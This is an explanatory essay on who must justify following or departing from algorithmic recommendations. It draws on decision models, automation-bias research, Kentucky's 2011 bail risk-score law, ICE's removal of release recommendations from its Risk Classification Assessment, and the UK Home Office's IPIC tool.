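# Burden of proof in algorithmic decision-making: who must give reasons, those who follow a system's output or those who depart from it

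## How a recommendation shifts the burden of justification

Public agencies, courts, hospitals, insurers and employers use computer systems that recommend what to do in individual cases, but they often leave the final decision to a person. A rule, often unwritten, determines whether that person must justify following the recommendation or departing from it. In law, the side with the "burden of proof" on a disputed point must bring evidence and loses the point if the evidence falls short. People who decide with these systems have much the same duty, usually outside court.

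In a hypothetical case, an official reviews claims for a housing benefit. For each claim, the screen shows the estimated chance that the claimant has undeclared income, say 70%, and proposes an investigation. If she clicks "accept", the next case loads, but if she clicks "reject", she must type an explanation before she can continue. Agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes five minutes, so with sixty claims to get through she has an incentive to agree, even though nobody has told her to. The UK Home Office has used a form of similar design in immigration enforcement.

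The 70% is a prediction, an estimate of a fact or an outcome, while "investigate" is a recommendation, an action the system proposes. One prediction can support several recommendations. The agency could have set the system to propose a letter asking for bank statements, or to propose nothing below 90%. In *Who decides?*, a Minneapolis Fed article on bail algorithms, McKay (2025) describes the step from prediction to action as normative. This is right, because no amount of data about claimants can settle how much suspicion justifies an investigation.

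The official is the reviewer, the person who sees the output and has formal authority over the decision. Deference means deciding as the system recommends, and departure, or an override, means deciding otherwise. The burden of justification is the duty to give reasons or evidence for a choice, along with the consequences of failing to give them. The default is the choice that stands when nobody gives any reasons or evidence. On the housing form the default is the recommendation, but a statute could require an official to write down grounds before opening an investigation. The default would then be to leave the claimant alone, whatever the system recommended.

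A rule that an official "must give reasons" leaves open who must give them, how strong they must be, and who checks them. A drop-down menu that includes "other" imposes no real burden, while a demand for documents that disprove the score may be impossible to meet. The same form imposes a far heavier burden when supervisors read every entry and bring it up at the annual appraisal than when no supervisor reads it and the official loses only the time spent typing.

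### Four possible rules

On the matter of who must give reasons, an organisation has four options.

- Reasons for departure only. This is the housing form. It makes sense if the system is usually right and officials tend to overrule it on a hunch, and it helps to keep like cases alike. It also makes every correction of the system more expensive than every failure to correct it.
- Reasons for deference only. The official may reject the proposal freely but must explain an investigation. This suits actions that do serious harm when they are mistaken. Its drawback is that it taxes good advice along with bad.
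- Reasons for both. Every decision leaves a record, at the price of more work per case, and a good deal depends on whether "the system recommended it" counts as a reason.
- Reasons for neither. The official decides quickly and on her own judgment, and nobody can later reconstruct why.

### Beliefs and costs

A recommendation can change a reviewer's decision by giving her new information. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a second way, in which the recommendation also changes how bad a mistake would be for her.

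Their running example is a judge who must either detain a defendant (the safe action) or release him (the risky one). A designer first picks a rule that turns the machine's data into one of two recommendations. Before deciding, the judge sees the recommendation, the file that is also available to the machine, and information the machine lacks, such as how the defendant answers questions in court. Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble results in a loss of c₁, and releasing someone who then causes trouble results in a loss of c₂. Without a recommendation, a judge who wants to minimize expected loss should release the defendant whenever the probability of trouble is at most c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

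If the machine recommends detention, the judge revises her estimate of the risk, as she would with any evidence. In the model, the recommendation also adds a penalty Δ to her loss from a release that goes wrong, because she would have erred against advice. Her cutoff for release therefore falls to c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ). With made-up values of 1 for c₁ and 3 for c₂, she would release at any risk up to 25% without the penalty. A Δ of 4 lowers the cutoff to 12.5%. A defendant whose risk she puts at 20% after taking the recommendation into account is then detained only because of the penalty.

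The penalty may come from institutions, through audits and public backlash, or from psychology, since people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and may measure both against the recommended action. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the penalty to be larger for one kind of error than the other. A doctor who orders a needless test against advice annoys an insurer, while one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit. McKay points to a related asymmetry in bail and lending, where mistaken releases and loans come to light but nobody learns how a jailed defendant or rejected borrower would have behaved.

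As the penalty grows, reviewers follow the recommendation at least as often as before, and usually more often. Their decisions get no better by the designer's own standard, and may get worse, because they stop acting on information only they have. In some settings, giving no recommendation is better than giving any. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that a system should sometimes withhold its recommendation in close cases, where it would add little information but still bring the penalty.

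These results assume that the reviewer and the designer give the two errors the same relative weight. If they do not, a penalty for departing can move decisions toward what the designer wants, which may be what policymakers intend. The economist Alex Albright, whose work McKay reports, explains a change in Kentucky judges' bail decisions this way, arguing that the legislature that issued the recommendation took on some of the blame for leniency.

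### A worked example

In the main version of the model, only a mistaken departure carries an extra penalty. A box on a form imposes a flat penalty, since the official has to fill it in whether she is right or wrong to depart. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this case as an extension, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. All the numbers here are illustrative.

Let q be the official's estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. She receives 10 units of blame if she follows a wrong recommendation or departs from a right one. Her expected blame is therefore 10q if she follows the recommendation and 10(1 − q) if she departs from it. Departing brings less expected blame once q exceeds 0.5, so she chooses whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be right.

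Now suppose the box adds 2 to the official's expected loss when she departs from the recommendation. That loss becomes 10(1 − q) + 2, so she departs only if q, the probability that the system is wrong, exceeds 0.6. She will follow the system even when she is 55% sure that it has made a mistake. If the agency instead adds the 2 only when she follows the system, the threshold falls to 0.4, and she will sometimes overrule advice that she thinks is probably correct.

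Reviewers are often blamed less for a wrong decision if they followed a recommendation, because they can say "I did what the system said." Suppose this protection reduces the blame for wrongly following the system from 10 to 4, while the blame for wrongly departing from it stays at 10. Let q be the probability that the recommendation is wrong. If a reviewer must give reasons only when she departs, and giving them adds a burden of 2, she departs when 10(1 − q) + 2 is less than 4q, or when q exceeds about 0.86.

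| Rule | Threshold without cover | Threshold with cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for departure only | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Reasons for deference only | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Reasons for both | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Reasons for neither | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Requiring reasons for both choices lowers the threshold for departing only to about 0.71, because writing them takes the same effort either way and the official still has cover when she follows the system. Suppose she accurately puts the chance of a wrong recommendation at 70% in each of a hundred claims. She still follows the system every time and makes about seventy mistakes, whereas departing would have led to about thirty. To bring the threshold down to 0.5, the agency would have to remove the cover or make justifying deference take 3 units more effort than justifying departure. If only departures require reasons and writing them takes more than 4 units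 of effort, she never departs, even when she is certain that the system is wrong.

In this calculation, requiring reasons for both choices gives the same result as requiring reasons for neither, which is hard to believe of real offices. The example holds q fixed, but having to write a reason may send the official back to the file, and what she finds there may change her mind. The example also treats writing a reason only as a burden, even though a supervisor or a court can later read it. Experiments are needed to find out whether either effect is large.

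*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people depart from a system's output less often when doing so takes more work. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections, missing more wrong figures but also changing fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the workers were and how long they took. Extra work therefore discourages both good and bad departures, and its effect on accuracy depends on how well reviewers judge when to depart. However, the workers risked no blame, and entering a number is less demanding than defending a decision.

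### Automation bias

Cover and paperwork mean that a person needs stronger doubts before departing from a recommendation. Automation bias can weaken those doubts or keep them from arising. It is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 cockpit study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulator to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Following wrong advice in this way is an error of commission. A pilot who misses a drift in altitude because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission.

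Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence available to them, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. They don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as bias. On that view, the official with sixty claims may not be biased, and the fault would lie with whoever set her quota.

A system's recommendation can have a very large effect on people's judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers classified 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers planted errors in 12 of 40 cases, after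 ten faultless ones to build trust, so these numbers do not carry over to an ordinary clinic.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting advice that is better than their own judgment, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with the general public on a task with AI advice. The cadets showed automation bias, counted as following incorrect advice, in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public, but they were at least as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice.

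A reviewer who trusts a system's recommendation and one who doubts it but wants protection from blame both click "accept", so an observer cannot tell them apart. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of clinicians, most of them nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. This suggests that trust only partly explains acceptance. Participants could also have been saving effort or had difficulty checking the advice, and the study does not show which. The reason matters when choosing a remedy, because training reviewers to doubt the system does little if they already doubt it and defer to protect themselves.

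### Who takes the blame

The worked example assumed that following the system reduces blame, but sometimes the person who followed it takes most of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. People hold the nearest human operator responsible for a failure, even though the operator had only limited control over the system, and the technology's reputation stays intact.

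People can be blamed both for overriding an automatic system and for failing to override one. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and operators who thought there was too much water overrode the automatic system and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software misclassified her and the safety driver failed to override it. The car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief nonetheless suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the similar example of a nurse who is blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous advice.

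Elish does not claim this always happens. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the press took notice.

Experiments on blame have had mixed results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 participants read about a bank's lending team that had made a mistake, in most versions a harmful one such as discrimination. Participants assigned the human member between 7 and 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, apparently because they saw the AI as less free to act otherwise. By contrast, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous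 Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, though occupants of fully automated cars still received some blame. Neither compares a person who followed a recommendation with one who rejected it, so neither measures how much following a recommendation protects a person from blame.

How responsible reviewers feel is a separate matter. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone while an AI could block some of the six possible actions. People left with one action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Two real options were enough to restore the feeling. The housing official has two buttons, so by this evidence she would probably feel responsible for what she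 clicks.

In the example, a crumple zone raises the official's blame for wrongly following the system. If that blame is 15 instead of 10, and the effort of writing reasons is set at zero, the threshold for departing drops to 0.4, so she should depart more readily. This helps only if she has grounds for doubt. If she can't see the claimant's bank records, or has no time to read them, she takes more blame without making better decisions.

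### What an agreement rate can show

To show that their reviewers really review recommendations, organisations often cite the departure rate (the share of cases in which reviewers decide against the recommendation) or its complement, the agreement rate. But the same rate can result from very different reviewing. Suppose three offices each handle 1,000 recommendations and report 95% agreement. In the first, 50 recommendations were wrong and the reviewers rejected exactly those. In the second, 200 were wrong and the reviewers rejected only 50 of them. In the third, the reviewers rejected every twentieth case without reading it.

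*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high rate of human corrections to a system's output does not prove good oversight, and calls for reviews of individual cases alongside the numbers. An average rate can also hide large differences in how one office treats its cases. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who studies the candidates a tool has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button.

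To tell the offices apart, we also need to know whether each recommendation was right and what reviewers would have done without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which studies rulings that courts enter when a defendant does not respond, uses both facts. It counts over-reliance only where the AI was wrong, the assisted reviewer followed it, and unassisted reviewers got the point right. By this measure, assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its incorrect advice.

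Langer, Lazar and Baum make a similar argument about the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts a checklist, which might cover whether staff have had training and whether a stop button exists, with a study of whether overseers actually detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The study is much more informative, but it needs cases with a known right answer. A benefits office can build a test set from old files, but this is harder for a bail court because nobody knows whether a defendant jailed until trial would have returned to court if released.

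## Bail and immigration detention in the United States: adding and removing a recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. The judge may require money bail, which the defendant must post before going home, or may release the defendant without it. In Kentucky this usually happens in a phone call that doesn't include the defendant. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, phones a judge, describes the charges and the incident, and gets a decision in a few minutes.

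Kentucky began giving its judges a recommendation in June 2011, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and detains immigrants, withdrew a recommendation from its officers in June 2017. Both changes took effect overnight, so researchers could compare decisions made just before and just after.

### Kentucky's risk score and House Bill 463

Before the call, the pretrial officer calculated a risk score to predict whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the version Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013, a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, by far the most of any item. A previous failure to appear in court, earlier misdemeanor convictions and a history of drug or alcohol abuse each added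 2, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and the judge heard the risk level but not the points.

A defendant with a pending case, a missed court date, some misdemeanor convictions and a history of drug abuse scores 13, and the officer reports a moderate risk. If he also cannot show any means of support, he gets one more point, and the officer reports a high risk.

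House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, did not change this calculation. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges now had to give a reason, but only if they departed from the recommendation by requiring money bail from a low- or moderate-risk defendant. This requirement was about as light as such a rule can be, because in practice a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

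The legislature set the cut-off well beyond existing practice. About 90% of cases fell into the two lower levels, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright estimates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14.

### Isolating the recommendation

The scores existed both before and after the law, so Kentucky offers a rare chance to see the effect of adding a recommendation while the prediction stays the same. If judges treat a recommendation purely as information, House Bill 463 should have changed nothing, because the recommendation was based entirely on the risk level they already had. If a recommendation also changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge, money bail should have become rarer, but only for defendants below the cut-off.

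Albright examined about 131,000 initial bail decisions. She excluded charges for which the same law directed police to write a citation instead of making an arrest, because the mix of those cases would have changed even without the recommendation. She compared the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, whom the recommendation did not cover. Relative to the high-risk group, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. The rise came as soon as the law took effect and appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

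Her second comparison is narrower and more convincing. It is between defendants who scored 13 and those who scored 14, whose predicted risk is nearly the same. After the law, those who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The recommendation did not cause all of this gap, because the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for them, and defendants who scored 14 were more likely to have a felony record. But both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the base rate of 16% among defendants who scored 14.

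The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some of them had been deciding without it, part of the 6.2 points reflects new information. The records do not show what was discussed on each call, so Albright estimated how often judges had already used the level. She compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference there of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio is about 0.8, which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. New information in the other 20% can account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the recommendation itself accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or an increase of 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

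The correction assumes that judges had consulted the level equally often at both lines, and that those who had ignored it reacted like the rest once they had to hear it. The "before" estimates are also imprecise, because Kentucky had reweighted its questions in March 2011, which left less than three months of usable data before the law. A cruder check still supports the result. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanor charge and had no risk points, so the words "low risk" can hardly have told a judge anything new about them. They too became about 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, from a base of 66%.

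### Cover or effort

Albright's explanation is that the legislature takes some of the blame when a judge makes a lenient mistake. Her direct evidence is anecdotal and comes from outside Kentucky. Judges in New York City, for instance, routinely said that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail went on to kill, and critics of the district attorney complained that the bail did not match the risk assessment.

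House Bill 463 introduced a recommendation showing judges what the state preferred and, on the same day, a requirement to explain any decision that departed from it. Some judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid having to explain, rather than because the state preferred it. In an abstract for the Minneapolis Fed, Albright writes more broadly of recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which fits either reason.

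Saying "flight risk" takes a second, so having to give a reason seems unlikely to deter a judge who really wanted money bail. But the pattern across risk scores fits cover, or protection from blame, less well than one might expect. Cover matters only if the released defendant gets into trouble. If it takes 6 units off the blame for a release that goes wrong, it is worth 0.3 units on average for a defendant with a 5% chance of trouble and 2.4 for one with a 40% chance. The effort of giving a reason is the same for both. If cover were the whole explanation, the law should have made little difference to misdemeanor defendants with no risk points, yet they gained about as many percentage points as anyone else. I would not call this decisive, because the number of decisions that changed also depends on how many judges were undecided, and more may have been undecided in the easy cases.

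A third possibility, between these two, is that a reason may be easy to state but hard to find. A judge may, out of habit, set bail of a few hundred dollars for every first-time shoplifter. When the officer asks why, "flight risk" is an implausible answer for a defendant with a steady address and no missed court dates. On this account, the duty to give reasons works by exposing decisions that were made without any, which would explain the effect among defendants who are obviously low-risk. Kentucky's data cannot separate these explanations. That would take a state that introduced only the recommendation or only the duty to give reasons.

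### Why most judges still departed

Stevenson (2018) studied the same law earlier, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, and found less encouraging results. The median judge still departed from the recommendation in about two thirds of eligible cases. The share of defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also rose.

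These findings are compatible with Albright's. An increase of half raises 31% to about 47%, which still leaves more than half of eligible defendants facing money bail. Among those with 13 points, just below the cut-off, more than 70% still faced it. Albright's data also end two years after the law, so they would not show any later fading of the effect.

Many defendants given money bail post it and are released, and a Kentucky judge can change the terms for those who have not posted it within 24 hours. If 15 more of every hundred eligible defendants avoided money bail but only about 4 more were released, then most of those who benefited would have been released anyway, and the law would have spared them only the payment.

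The fading also favors the explanations based on giving reasons over those based on cover. The statute kept recommending release, so any cover it gave judges should have lasted, whereas the effect of having to give a reason could fade quickly as judges got used to saying "flight risk". But cover can also weaken if voters keep blaming judges for the crimes of people they released, and Kentucky elects its judges.

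Nobody seems to have checked judges' reasons. Criminal Legal News's *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that no one oversaw whether judges used or rejected the assessments, and that more than half of the early gain in releases had disappeared by 2016. Judges were left to set their own standards, and the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which covers Kentucky and Virginia, found great variation in how closely individual judges followed the recommendations.

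According to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article, judges departed from the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level. Researchers saw no racial gap in release rates before the law but found one after it. The gap is hard to interpret because the moderate level runs from 6 to 13 points, so two people with the same label may differ a good deal, and because judges in some parts of the state took up the law more readily than in others. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends. Still, a rule that accepts any reason leaves room for unequal treatment, because a judge can easily cite "flight risk" for any defendant.

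### Whether judges improve on the algorithm

Requiring a better reason than "flight risk" would make sense if most departures were mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the best evidence that they are. It studies a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges often overrode a risk tool, jailing people with low scores and releasing people with high ones.

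Releasing more defendants leads to more missed court dates whoever chooses them, so comparing a lenient judge's record with a strict one's would be unfair. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the benchmark was the result of releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. The judge had jailed some of those people, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. But cases reached judges more or less at random, so the defendants one judge jailed resembled defendants whom another released, and the researchers used this similarity to estimate the missing outcomes.

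By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made departures that were no better than random. On average, departures raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The comparison tests only how well judges choose whom to release, given how many they release. It does not address whether the city jails too many people, or whether a modest chance of a missed court date justifies weeks in jail. It also depends on the estimates for jailed defendants, although the results held up when those estimates were made in several other ways. Even with those limits, it is evidence against the assumption that a judge's discretion usually corrects the algorithm.

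A burden on every departure would not necessarily remove the bad ones. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so a uniform burden would probably discourage both groups. The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while unskilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Unskilled judges were also more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, and more of them had worked in law enforcement.

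This is a reason to ask judges a more specific question. A judge who cites "flight risk" for departing from the score only contradicts it, because the score already estimates flight risk. It would be more useful to require judges to state what they know that the score leaves out, for example that the defendant has just started drug treatment. The skilled judges could presumably answer, while the others might look harder at the file or might just learn which answers satisfy the form. Angelova and colleagues did not test which of these would happen.

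### ICE's Risk Classification Assessment

Unlike Kentucky's judges, ICE officers work for the agency that made the arrest and answer to supervisors. The law also puts the burden of proof on the person in custody. An immigrant who is eligible for release stays in detention unless he shows "to the satisfaction of the officer" that he poses no danger and is likely to appear for later proceedings, according to the regulation that the federal judge Hellerstein (2020) quotes in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*.

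The Risk Classification Assessment was meant to make detention less automatic. Koulish (2018) recounts in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* that a 2009 ICE study recommended such a tool to remedy excessive detention, and that the agency had it running nationwide by January 2013. The software rates flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high. In its original form, it could recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of bond, or release, or it could refer the case to a supervisor. Officers and supervisors could override it. A recommendation to release gave an officer a reason to weigh against the legal default.

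ICE removed the lenient options one at a time. In the New York field office, the tool last recommended bond in February 2015 and last recommended release on June 5, 2017. In Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, an ICE spokesman confirmed the second change and said deportation officers always make the final decision. He also said the tool could still make recommendations about bond, but the New York records through September 2019 contain none after February 2015.

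Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions before and after June 5, 2017, when the tool stopped recommending release. The share of immigrants who got release or bond fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode the tool's detention recommendations only slightly more often after the change, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. If officers had been judging each case for themselves, with the tool as one input among several, they should have overridden it far more often.

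Even before the change, ICE officers' deference to the tool depended on what it recommended. Hausman found that they overrode well over half of its release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. Bail judges in one criminal court study he cites showed the opposite pattern, overriding 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing With Impunity*, conclude that officers' punitive use of detention defeated attempts at reform from the top.

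The need for protection from blame would explain the asymmetry, since an officer needs it when a release goes wrong but hardly ever for a needless detention. But the officers may also have been doing what their superiors wanted. That explanation is simpler, and it does not apply to an independent judge.

### Why the recommendation cannot be separated from the score

Kentucky changed the recommendation but not the score, whereas ICE changed both at once. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020), written by lawyers for detained immigrants in a class action against the agency, describes one revision to the scoring. A total of 10 points made a person high risk. Until June 2017, people who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014 got 14 points for it, while those who had entered earlier got 0 and those with an unknown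 entry date got 1. Afterward all three groups apparently got 14, so someone who had crossed the border in 2005 could become high risk without any change in their conduct.

ICE also changed the tool so that it referred cases to supervisors two thirds less often, and field offices received an email stating that the tool's recommendations would now comply with the president's executive orders on immigration enforcement. An officer who detained more people that June may have been reacting to the missing recommendation, the higher scores or the email. Hausman acknowledges that he cannot measure the effects of the new scores and the new recommendations separately, and Albright prefers the evidence from Kentucky partly for this reason.

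The score may never have been a pure prediction. Evans and Koulish (2020), the first researchers to obtain the algorithm, argue in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences drove it. If they are right, the 2017 change would not have been a clean test even if it had left the score unchanged, because the score already reflected a view about whom to detain.

*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) presents evidence that officers began rejecting release recommendations in February 2017, four months before the software changed, and describes the June change as formalizing what they were already doing. This suggests that the release recommendation had lost much of its influence on officers by the time ICE removed it. It does not contradict Hausman, whose method looks for a sudden break in June on top of any earlier trend.

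### Low-risk detainees in New York

In *Declaration of David Hausman*, Hausman (2020) gave the court yearly figures from New York that help establish the order of events. The table covers only people whom the tool rated low on both flight risk and danger.

| Year | Cases | Tool: detain | Tool: release | Tool: refer to supervisor | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from Jan. 7) | 151 | 95 | 56 | 0 | 44% |
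| 2014 | 331 | 96 | 234 | 1 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 44 | 79 | 1 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 31 | 82 | 0 | 58% |
| 2017 | 244 | 24 | 148 | 72 | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 19 | 0 | 144 | 97% |
| 2019 (to Sept. 30) | 70 | 8 | 0 | 62 | 96% |

In 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 of these people, all of them before June 6. Only 36 of that year's 244 people got release or bond, so ICE must have overridden at least 112 of the 148 recommendations. In 2016 it must have overridden at least 35 of 82. This fits the claim that officers became stricter before the software did, though the minimum for 2015 was already high, at 49 of 79.

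After June 2017 the tool seldom recommended detention for low-risk people. In 2018 it recommended detention for 19 of them and referred another 144 to a supervisor without a recommendation. ICE detained 158 of these 163 people. Automation bias cannot explain most of those detentions, because the tool had not recommended them. The tool had stopped giving a reason for release, and without one the default was detention.

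In 2013, by contrast, the tool recommended detention for 95 low-risk people and ICE detained only 66 without bond, so ICE departed from the recommendation in the immigrant's favor at least 29 times.

ICE detained 53% of low-risk people without bond over the whole period before the change and 96% over the whole period after it. The later group still counted as low risk under the harsher scoring, so if anything they should have had a better case for release.

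### Reasons that nobody read

In court, ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. It argued that a supervisor made the final decision in each case, and that most of the people it arrested in New York had convictions or pending charges (2,108 of 2,477 in fiscal year 2019). Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed. In March 2020 he barred the New York office from applying practices stricter than those it had used before June 6, 2017.

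ICE responded by requiring officers to write their reasons for each custody decision on a worksheet. On paper, officers now had to justify detention as well as release. That November the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Judith Almodovar, an ICE manager testifying on the agency's behalf. She said that the office had changed no practices and had "only added the worksheet". It still used the version of the tool that could not recommend release, and officers still took the tool's recommendation into account. Nobody was assigned to review completed worksheets. When the lawyers showed her one that listed a single factor, she replied that the officer might have considered others without writing them down.

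This testimony came from the side opposing the one Belsher and colleagues were arguing for. According to the testimony, officers had the burden of giving reasons for detaining someone, but if those reasons were poor or incomplete, the officers faced no consequences and the person stayed in detention.

Requiring written reasons can also change what officials do. Hausman cites research by Mummolo on the New York City police, who had to start providing extra documentation for street stops. Officers then stopped fewer people, and their searches turned up contraband more often. No algorithm was involved, but the burden fell on the intrusive action.

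The New York lawsuit went to settlement talks in 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, but the dispute continued. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025) reports figures from the plaintiffs' attorneys showing that the New York office released one person and offered bond to nobody from January 2024 to February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. Most of those months came before the change of president in January 2025.

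Meanwhile, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, was examining officers' reasons for releasing people. HSToday reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended detaining, or about 3%. The inspector general sampled 266 of these releases and found insufficient justification for 190. The office that oversaw the process had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had not given the job to anyone else. In *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, the inspector general recommended a formal policy on documenting the reasons for decisions, "especially when deviating" from the tool's recommendation. The sample included only releases that went against the tool's recommendation, so it does not show how well officers had justified detentions that followed the recommendation.

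## The UK Home Office tool that asks for reasons only when officials reject it

Officials at the UK Home Office, which enforces immigration law, use a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to choose which cases to work on and what action to consider. They have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. ICE at least asked officers to account for every custody decision on its worksheet, even if nobody read the answers.

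### How IPIC chooses cases

IPIC runs on what the Home Office calls business rules. The department told the ICO that a rule includes or excludes certain conditions to recommend which immigration action an official could consider next. The program applies the rule to the widest possible pool of records, and staff can then narrow the results. The stated aim is to give staff more time for casework by saving them from searching for the next record.

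The Home Office keeps the rules secret, but a hypothetical rule might pick out everyone whose asylum claim has failed, who has no appeal pending and whose passport is on file, and recommend that an official consider removal. Such a rule checks whether certain facts are in a database rather than estimating a probability, and whoever wrote it has already decided that those facts make removal worth considering. The Home Office pointed to this distinction in November 2024, when it told the Guardian that IPIC is a rules-based system and does not use machine learning.

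In principle such a rule is easier to review than a statistical score, because an official who knows the conditions can check each one. But it goes wrong whenever a record is wrong or out of date, as Home Office records sometimes are. *Automating the hostile environment*, published by the London campaign group Privacy International in October 2024, points to thousands of cases in which the department's systems listed people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. If a record omits an appeal lodged last week, the official will find the appeal only by looking outside the record that produced the recommendation.

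According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, IPIC uses data well beyond immigration status, including names, dates of birth, nationality, detention details, health, vulnerabilities, ethnic origin, biometric data and criminal convictions. It also uses "associations data", which link a person to others who have had dealings with the criminal justice system. Staff can filter cases by ten criteria, including location, and the system allows filtering by nationality. In 2020, the Home Office agreed under threat of litigation to withdraw a visa tool that discriminated between nationalities.

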